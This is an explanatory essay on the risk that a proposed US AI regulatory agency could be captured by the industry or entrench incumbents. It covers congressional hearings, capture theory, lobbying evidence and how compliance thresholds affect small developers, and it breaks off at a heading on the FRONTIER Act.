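# Regulatory capture of a new AI agency and how institutional design can reduce the risk

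## The proposed AI agency and the objection to it

A regulatory agency is a government body that applies a law to an industry. The legislature passes a statute in broad terms, and the agency writes detailed, binding rules, grants and withdraws permission to operate, inspects firms, and punishes those that break the rules. The United States has agencies for medicines, nuclear power and the stock market, but not for artificial intelligence. Since 2023, senators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed creating one, and critics have answered that it would mainly benefit the companies already leading the industry.

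Some American agencies have a single head. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has one administrator, whom the president chooses and can dismiss. Other agencies are commissions, whose members decide by vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, has five seats, with terms that end in different years. Congress designed commissions to be somewhat independent of the president, but it is unclear how much of that independence remains after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

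Three terms recur in the proposals. A threshold is the level above which a developer's duties begin. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. A licence is permission for a firm to carry on an activity, and the regulator can revoke it. Nobody may run a nuclear power plant in the US without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Pre-market approval is permission to sell a particular product. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. In principle, a licensed firm can release new products without asking again, while a firm that needs pre-market approval has to wait each time.

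### The 2023 proposal

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, and Altman proposed three (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The first was to create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of ..." and can revoke the licence. The second was to set safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. The third was to require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. The plan would therefore license the developer and also require something close to pre-market approval for the model.

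Altman was less sure where the threshold should go. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which is harder to define, and gave the examples of manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers below the threshold would work under a lighter framework. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

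The senators liked what they heard. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations pleading with Congress for regulation. Lindsey Graham made a comparison with nuclear plants. Peter Welch wanted an independent commission, like those Congress had set up when railroads were exploiting farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. The law firm Pillsbury listed these three and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a more sceptical account from Understanding AI, quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, telling reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

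At the same hearing, Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported creating one, named regulatory capture. He feared regulation for show in which "we just keep out the little players", because only the big ones could carry the burden. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal also worried about rules that help big firms get bigger, and said that companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked its own expertise. One exchange gave a small illustration of how capture might begin. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who were qualified.

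An academic writing in The Conversation soon afterwards made the same objection, that the industry might compromise a new agency. The article added that only a handful of companies could afford to train the largest models, so a new kind of monopoly might be forming. Together, these points support the suspicion that a licence would shield OpenAI from competition, because OpenAI already had the staff and capital to satisfy a licensing agency and a younger rival might not.

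Altman had anticipated some of this. He told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He also told Booker that few companies would ever be able to train the most capable models, and that a small number is easier to watch. That last remark is a fair point about supervision, but a critic of entrenchment would expect a leading firm to make it.

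### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In early September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five pillars:

- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection for consumers and children

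The licensing pillar reached further than Altman's proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register with the oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for use in high-risk situations. A small firm with a modest model for a sensitive use might therefore have to register. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body could audit companies that applied for licences.

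Hawley told the May hearing that agencies usually get captured, but four months later he endorsed a framework that would create one. The framework also included the alternative he preferred. In May he had asked why Congress should not simply "let people sue you", and the framework included a private right of action, which lets injured people take a company to court themselves. They could still sue if the oversight body enforced the rules weakly. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year. Congress has never enacted the licensing regime.

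### Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, before a different committee and under a new administration. This time he said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" for American competitiveness, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. The hearing was mostly about the race with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) notes that he said little about safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023.

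The reversal counts against the simplest version of the objection, that OpenAI asked for licensing to protect itself from competitors. A company that expects approval rules to protect it has no obvious reason to call them disastrous. But asking for regulation had also become less welcome in Washington, so the reversal is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives in either year. It is no evidence of who would gain from the rules, which depends on how much compliance would cost a leading company compared with a newcomer.

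### Where things stand in December 2026

The federal government has begun to control model releases without an AI agency. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The risks of an agency should be compared with those of this arrangement. Private bargaining with the White House also has a capture problem, because a start-up would presumably find it harder to get a meeting than a large company would.

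On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and part of its purpose is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). By 16 October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The 120-day deadline falls in February 2027. A task force can advise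 and apply pressure, but a licensing power would need a statute.

In September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. In the same week, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their later, narrower bill, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By late November no frontier AI bill, including the FRONTIER Act, had reached a floor vote. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames much of the delay on committees competing for jurisdiction. The chairs who blocked the bills will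 lose their posts when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the president can still veto legislation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push any successful bill towards light regulation.

Americans seem to want rules for AI but to distrust the AI company leaders who are most eager to help write them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent favoured safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

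### Who wants what

Supporters of a new agency point to the age of the existing laws. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in 2023 that there is "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* accepts this but notes that Congress wrote the FTC's main statute in 1914, for an industrial economy. A dozen regulators each handling AI in their own sector would not add up to a national policy either. The Brookings model is a specialist agency that identifies a risk, convenes industry experts to draft a code of conduct with its own staff, decides whether the code is good enough, and enforces it. The drafting step would bring in knowledge the government lacks, but it would also let the industry help write the first draft of its own rules.

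Ramzanali and Lenhart, writing on 2 December 2026, want an agency with a wider remit. They argue that the government has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching laws meant for other industries, much as programmers build up technical debt when they take shortcuts that make every later addition to the code harder. AI models depend on web data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and Congress never wrote proper rules for those markets. In their view, a law for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary but would not fix that. Their expert agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, protect data and encourage competition. A legal duty to promote competition matters here because it would at least require the agency to consider how its own rules affect smaller firms.

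Others would rather use existing regulators. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She said that current authorities could act now, while a new agency would take time. The article in The Conversation argued similarly and proposed that the government license auditors instead of AI companies. Senator Chris Coons gave Montgomery the standard reply, that existing bodies are short of money and legal powers, and she agreed.

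A third camp wants neither a new agency nor a large new role for the old ones. Its members worry more about losing innovation and the race with China than about capture. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, would accept a narrow law that deals with core concerns. Hawley suggested lawsuits, another way to do without a regulator, and thought the threat of a huge claim would achieve much of what a regulator would. Marcus objected at the hearing that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps on AI.

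The companies do not fit neatly into any of these camps. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run standards body in the summer of 2026, and Altman praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Zuckerberg's reported opposition is only weak evidence that an agency would not serve large technology companies, because a rule can favour some incumbents over others.

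### Two claims inside one objection

People who warn about capture often make two claims at once. In a single answer, Marcus worried both that the agency would look busy while "nothing really happens" and that its burdens would keep small companies out. These are different failures, since an agency that does nothing imposes no burdens, and they need different evidence.

The capture claim is that AI companies would come to steer the agency away from the public interest through the experts they lend it, the jobs they offer its staff, or the politicians they fund. Representative Thomas Massie made a version of this claim in reply to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for the politicians who pass them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view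 that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. To establish capture, a critic has to show that the industry's influence changed what the agency did. A rule that suits OpenAI is not enough evidence, since the public might want the same rule.

The entrenchment claim does not depend on companies influencing the agency. Suppose an honest agency requires safety tests that cost every covered developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the tests, while a company with $40 million would spend half. The rule would make the large company harder to displace, even if that company never lobbied for it and the tests are worth having. A threshold that exempted the smaller company would change that, but stricter limits on where officials may work after they leave the agency would not.

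## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he challenged the common assumption that governments regulated an industry to protect the public from it. He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can give them things they cannot get for themselves, such as a subsidy, a minimum price or a ban on new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States and had not let in any new major carriers since Congress created it in 1938.

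Voters put up with rules that favor an industry at their expense because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five AI companies by a total of $500 million a year, and 130 million households pay for it through higher prices. Each company gains an average of $100 million a year, more than enough to justify a team of lobbyists, while each household loses about $4, too little to make reading the draft rule worthwhile. Economists call this concentrated benefits and dispersed costs.

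In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit, and expects the large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Future competitors are even worse placed than consumers to influence the rules. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that the political process underrepresents entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market.

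The tendency Stigler described has exceptions. In 1978 Congress removed most federal controls on airline routes and fares, although most of the large airlines wanted to keep them.

### The three-part test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars had become too quick to find capture wherever an industry did well. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they reserve the word for cases in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic who alleges capture must first state what the public interest required, specifically enough for someone to disagree. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry worked for the change, and that its efforts plausibly explain at least part of it.

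*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, adapts a shorter definition from Carpenter and others, in which capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company lobbies successfully for a law that serves the public interest, or when it lobbies for a law that harms the public interest and fails.

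Both definitions cover rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use the word only in Stigler's sense, for established firms that back demanding rules to keep newcomers out. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. An AI agency could suffer from either kind, as Marcus feared at the 2023 hearing.

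The public interest is hard to define for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of these goals conflict, so a policy that seems good to an expert who cares most about innovation may look like capture to an expert on fairness. A critic can avoid part of this problem by judging the agency against the goal that the legislature wrote into the statute. If a law requires an agency to prevent catastrophic accidents, and the agency waives safety tests so that companies can release models sooner, it has departed from its mandate.

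Causation is harder still to show, as the European Union's AI Act illustrates. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how Google asked the EU in 2021 to make clear that open-source software was outside the Act, and how the final law exempted open-source AI systems, apart from high-risk systems and a few other categories. To call this capture, a critic would have to show that the exemption harms the public, although it also helps academics and small developers who build on open models. The critic would also have to show that Google's request made a difference, although many open-source developers wanted the same thing. The match between the request and the law is a starting point, but a draft that changed soon after a private meeting, or a clause copied from a company's submission, would be much stronger evidence.

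### Failures that resemble capture

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. A federal investigation found that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, calls the Minerals Management Service a textbook example of Stigler's theory.

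The gifts in that story are evidence of corruption. The better evidence of capture is that officials rubber-stamped inspection reports, because this changed how the industry was regulated. An inspector who accepts football tickets but writes an honest report has broken the rules without serving the industry. An industry can also capture an agency legally, through lobbying and the prospect of well-paid jobs.

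Incompetence can also produce decisions that suit the industry. Suppose an agency approves a dangerous model because nobody on its staff can interpret the test results. The developer benefits, but it did not cause the mistake. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a similar failure involving Facebook, where advertisers could target housing advertisements by race. According to the expert, some rules went unenforced for as long as ten years because the enforcers did not understand the technology and lacked the capacity to extend old rules to it. Better staff would help with that problem, but a ban on gifts would not. If companies lobbied to keep the agency short of staff, however, the failure could be a result of capture.

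Sometimes officials agree with a company because it is right. AI developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, and an agency that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. Agreement becomes suspicious when officials hear only from the industry, or when they keep their view after the evidence has turned against it.

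An industry can also secure favorable rules before an agency exists. If companies persuade a legislature to write an exemption into the statute, even an honest agency has to apply it. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have spared the company some requirements. Fixed terms and ethics rules for regulators, however strict, would not have affected him, because he was trying to change the legislation.

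Control by a president is a separate problem. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the current US administration has halted or dropped hundreds of enforcement cases against companies. A president who promised voters lighter regulation and then delivers it is exercising political control, which may be unwise but is not capture. If companies obtained the same policy with donations, the industry has captured regulation through the White House. The two can look identical from outside. Making the agency more independent of the president would block both, but it would also block a president whom voters elected to make a captured agency stricter.

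### The collusion condition

Stigler's account explains why an industry wants a favour better than it explains why an official would grant one. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole addressed the official's motive in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), using a model with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature sets the terms on which the firm operates but cannot see the firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds evidence that the costs are low. If it reports this, the legislature pays the firm less. If it hides the evidence, the firm keeps the extra profit and can share some with the agency's officials. In AI, the hidden evidence might be a failed safety test.

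A simplified version needs three quantities. Let S be what the industry gains from a favourable decision. An official can enjoy only a fraction k of that gain, because bribery is illegal and the legal substitutes, such as a job several years later, are slow and uncertain. Let r be what the official gains by doing the job honestly. Capture fails when

r ≥ kS

To prevent collusion, honest work must be worth at least kS to the official, where S is the decision's value to the industry and k is the share of that value the official could gain by colluding. If S is $500 million and k is 1 percent, honest work must be worth at least $5 million. An official earning $200,000 a year would take 25 years to earn that much.

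Even that comparison overstates the effect of salary. Pay counts towards r only if doing the industry a favour puts that pay at risk, because an official who keeps the job either way gains nothing extra from being honest. If exposure would cost the official $3 million in earnings and pension, and the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the expected loss is $600,000. Professional pride and public duty would have to be worth the other $4.4 million to the official. Some officials do value them that highly, but an agency should not rely on having such officials.

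If a ban on industry jobs cuts k to 0.1 percent, the official's share of the gain falls to $500,000, and the $600,000 expected loss is enough to prevent the deal. The deal also fails if k stays at 1 percent but the decision is worth only $50 million to the industry. Without either change, an official with a 20 percent chance of being exposed would need to have $25 million to lose, and no government job is worth that much. This suggests that capture is difficult to prevent with pay and punishment alone when a single decision is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

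Each main proposal for protecting an AI agency affects at least one of the three quantities, and most have a side effect.

| Design response | How it helps | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small developers | Lowers S, because strict rules hurt an incumbent's rivals less | Some dangerous models may escape the rules |
| Several commissioners with staggered terms | Lowers the S that any one official can deliver, because each has one vote | Decisions may take longer |
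| Protection from dismissal | Raises r, because a politician cannot punish honest work | Also protects a captured official, which lowers r |
| Limits on later industry jobs | Lowers k | May put off good candidates |
| Expertise requirements | Raises r, because experts value their reputation among peers | May raise k, because AI companies pay most for experts |
| Transparency | Raises r, because exposure becomes more likely | Officials may move discussions off the record |
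| Public participation | Lowers S, because opponents can find and challenge a favour in a draft | Companies may submit most of the comments |
| Independent verifiers | Lowers the S that officials control, because they no longer judge all the evidence | A verifier that developers pay has a large k of its own |

The condition is useful for comparing agency designs, but it cannot identify which agencies an industry has captured, because nobody can measure k or r precisely. For example, a single administrator could take the full $5 million, but with a five-member commission, an industry needs three votes. If those three members had to share the money, each would receive about $1.7 million, so a smaller r would be enough to keep them honest.

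### Capture without a deal

The collusion condition describes an official who knows that the decision is a favour, but officials can also favour an industry without knowing it. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis had absorbed the outlook of the banks they supervised, which he called cultural capture. Regulators tend to side with people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and trust people they know socially. None of this requires a payment, so lowering k does not help.

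Wei and colleagues looked for the same influences in AI policy. Group identity mattered little, except that lobbyists appeal to politicians of their own party. No interviewee thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believed financial regulators had with finance. Personal relationships mattered more. One interviewee attributed a company's influence partly to a single executive who was extroverted and knew everyone. Status came up as a concern in seven interviews. Politicians enjoy being close to "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it, and some executives dismiss experts outside the industry as out of date.

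Cultural capture fits the three-part test badly. Carpenter and Moss require intent and action by the industry, but a regulator may admire AI engineers even if no company has encouraged it. It is also hard to tell whether a regulator who sincerely shares the industry's views has been captured or simply agrees with them. Wei and colleagues concede that cultural capture is less clear-cut than the other kinds. Many of their interviewees thought specific remedies would mostly fail. The remaining suggestions were modest, such as hiring officials from varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem.

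### The evidence on AI companies

Interviews by Wei and colleagues are among the most direct evidence on how AI companies try to influence American policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

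The experts interviewed thought companies were mainly trying to change what policymakers believe. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. One example is presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academics who depend on industry money or computing power came up in ten. Information management, in which companies withhold awkward facts about their systems and publicise flattering ones, came up in nine, and influence through the media came up in seven. Experts in only four interviews considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time, and deliberate delay of official procedures came up in only one.

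Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Critics of Altman's 2023 licensing proposal usually describe a different danger. Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump against a national regulator is a closer example of what the interviewees feared.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought that AI companies were not yet trying to do this, because they had not found a way to make money from their products. That reason no longer applies, since the leading developers now sell their models on a very large scale. Another said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost alone keeps newcomers out. R Street describes a more open market, in which five or six companies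 have taken turns in the lead and about ten more are close behind. If so, incumbents do have competitors to hold back, and a motive to support rules that would do it. The disagreement is partly about how close to the leaders a company must be to count as a competitor.

Birhane and colleagues counted reports of industry influence in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had assembled specifically on capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final EU negotiations on the AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

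They found 249 instances, 79 in the first group and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. But how they chose the articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but they may be too low because journalists cannot report private meetings they never hear about.

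The total of 249 is not a count of captured policies. The list of mechanisms includes ignoring existing law, which was common in the articles and often concerned copyright or privacy, and a company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their data show that reports of attempted influence are common and varied, which is a reason for concern, but showing that there is an emergency would require evidence about outcomes.

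Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because researchers, politicians and the public all support new rules, and powerful organisations can use rules on a new technology to enrich themselves unjustly. The paper describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. Its argument concerns risk, so it supports designing an agency carefully but does not show that capture has happened.

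Lobbying figures show a similar pattern. According to research that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In the same year, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. One trade association spent $25 million advertising the benefits of AI.

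Some of this growth is probably defensive. Legislators in US states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in a single year, by R Street's count, and any industry facing that many bills would hire lobbyists. Industry's share of all lobbyists is more worrying than the growth. If industry employs 85 percent of them, officials will hear its arguments far more often than anyone else's, even if every lobbyist is honest.

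Election spending is larger. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. They also describe a new political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk owns car, rocket and social media companies as well as an AI company, so only part of his money can count as AI spending. The newer fund is easier to interpret because AI policy is its stated purpose. Under the three-part test, it is good evidence that the industry is trying to change policy. The remaining step is to find decisions that changed because of the money.

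### Hard cases

Suppose a leading developer already protects its models from theft, and asks an agency to require the same protection from every company with equally dangerous models. The rule would cost the developer almost nothing and its rivals a great deal. A former congressional staffer interviewed for the 2024 study gave this as a reason large companies might support regulation, since they can write their existing practices into law and force competitors to match them. But if stolen models are a real danger, the rule serves the public and does not meet the first part of the test for capture. The agency should not reject a sound rule because the company that proposed it will profit. The rule may still entrench the developer, and the agency might reduce that effect by giving smaller companies more time or help with the cost.

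A similar problem arises when companies and campaigners want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern after the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, while the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. R Street applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It accepts that many of them are sincere but argues that their concerns give large AI companies a respectable reason to support rules that raise their rivals' costs. In its view, the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly.

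That conclusion depends on whether the Baptists are right. R Street considers much of the concern about AI a moral panic. If that is correct, a costly safety rule mainly benefits the bootleggers. If the danger is real, the rule protects the public and the companies' profit is a side effect. Investigators can look for details that only the companies need. Safety advocates may need a test for dangerous capabilities, but they have no obvious need for a clause that lets existing licence holders design it, so such a clause is a sign that the bootleggers helped to write the law.

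Companies can also influence regulation by doing useful safety work. Yew and Judge argue that safety evaluations and company safety frameworks can steer regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. In 2024, for example, Anthropic responded to a proposed California law by arguing that the science of AI evaluations was too young for very prescriptive legislation. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety work is necessarily ineffective or that companies are insincere about it, which makes the case difficult to judge. If voluntary evaluations prevent as much harm as a law would have, the public has lost little. But if they are weaker, and legislators dropped the law because of them, the result could meet all three parts of the test.

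The same kind of doubt applies when industry funds technical experts to work in congressional offices, which have too few technical experts. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may help the office avoid bad ideas, or they may discourage strict rules that would have worked. To tell which, one could compare their advice with that of equally qualified experts who receive no industry money. If the advice is the same, the funding probably did not distort it.

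Finally, a company can accuse others of capture in order to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would donate to candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. The firm's motive does not make its warnings false, since a company that would lose from a captured regulator has good reason to look for signs of capture. But a company may also allege capture because honest regulation would hurt it.

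Wei and colleagues also cite Adler (2021), who found that talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. The old taxi rules may well have protected taxi owners at passengers' expense, but companies such as Uber had their own interest in removing them. The three-part test therefore applies to both the old rules and the deregulation.

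## How thresholds decide who bears the burden

The claim that regulation entrenches incumbents has three premises: compliance has a large fixed cost, a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones, and incumbents help set the threshold above which the rules apply. The usual reply is that a threshold exempts small companies and so puts the burden on the largest. The strength of that reply depends on what the threshold measures and who updates it.

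### Fixed costs

A fixed cost does not grow with a company's sales. A developer that has to publish a safety plan needs about the same number of lawyers and engineers to write it whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If every developer spends $20 million a year on compliance, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent.

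Some compliance costs do grow with the company. An auditor needs longer to examine a developer with dozens of models than a developer with one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues that disclosure is fairly cheap because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. But that is truer of the leading companies. When California passed an AI law later that year, the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They had therefore done part of the work of complying, while a newcomer would have to start from nothing.

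Measuring the cost against revenue can also exaggerate the burden, because an AI start-up may spend far more than it earns. If the company with $100 million in revenue spends $1 billion a year on development, the $20 million is only 2 percent of its spending, and investors who will fund the $1 billion can probably cover the extra $20 million. The cost matters most to a company trying to build a good model cheaply.

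### What an exemption changes

If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the company with $100 million pays nothing, while its large rival still pays $20 million. The exemption gives the newcomer a small cost advantage instead of entrenching the larger company.

That advantage ends when the newcomer's revenue reaches $500 million and its compliance cost jumps from zero to $20 million, or 4 percent of revenue. If it keeps 10 percent of revenue as profit before compliance costs, it earns $50 million just below the line and $30 million just above it. Its revenue would have to reach $700 million before its profit returned to $50 million, so it might postpone a product or let a partner make some of the sales to stay below the line. The exemption therefore ends at about the size where a company might begin to worry an incumbent.

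French companies seem to respond to this kind of incentive. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. Using this distortion and a model in which better managers run larger firms, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP in their main case, where wages adjust only partly, and at 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely.

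Some of the firms clustered at 49 employees may have more staff than they report. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues found signs of such under-reporting in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022). The comparison with AI is also loose, because a manufacturer can stop hiring at 49 for years, while an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would spend little time just below a $500 million threshold. The French result is a better guide to specialised developers that expect to stay near the threshold.

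By contrast, the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has no general exemption for small companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites' use of suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

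Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Google lost less business than other firms, so its share of the advertising and analytics markets grew. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the number of new apps fell by about half after the law took effect.

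These studies are evidence that a broad rule can favour large companies, but they do not show that fixed costs were the reason. A website shares responsibility for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so it may have kept Google because Google looked legally safer. AI customers might reason similarly. For example, a bank may prefer a large, audited developer to a small, unaudited one, even if the law exempts the small developer. In that case, a cheaper voluntary audit would help the small developer more than its exemption does.

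### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

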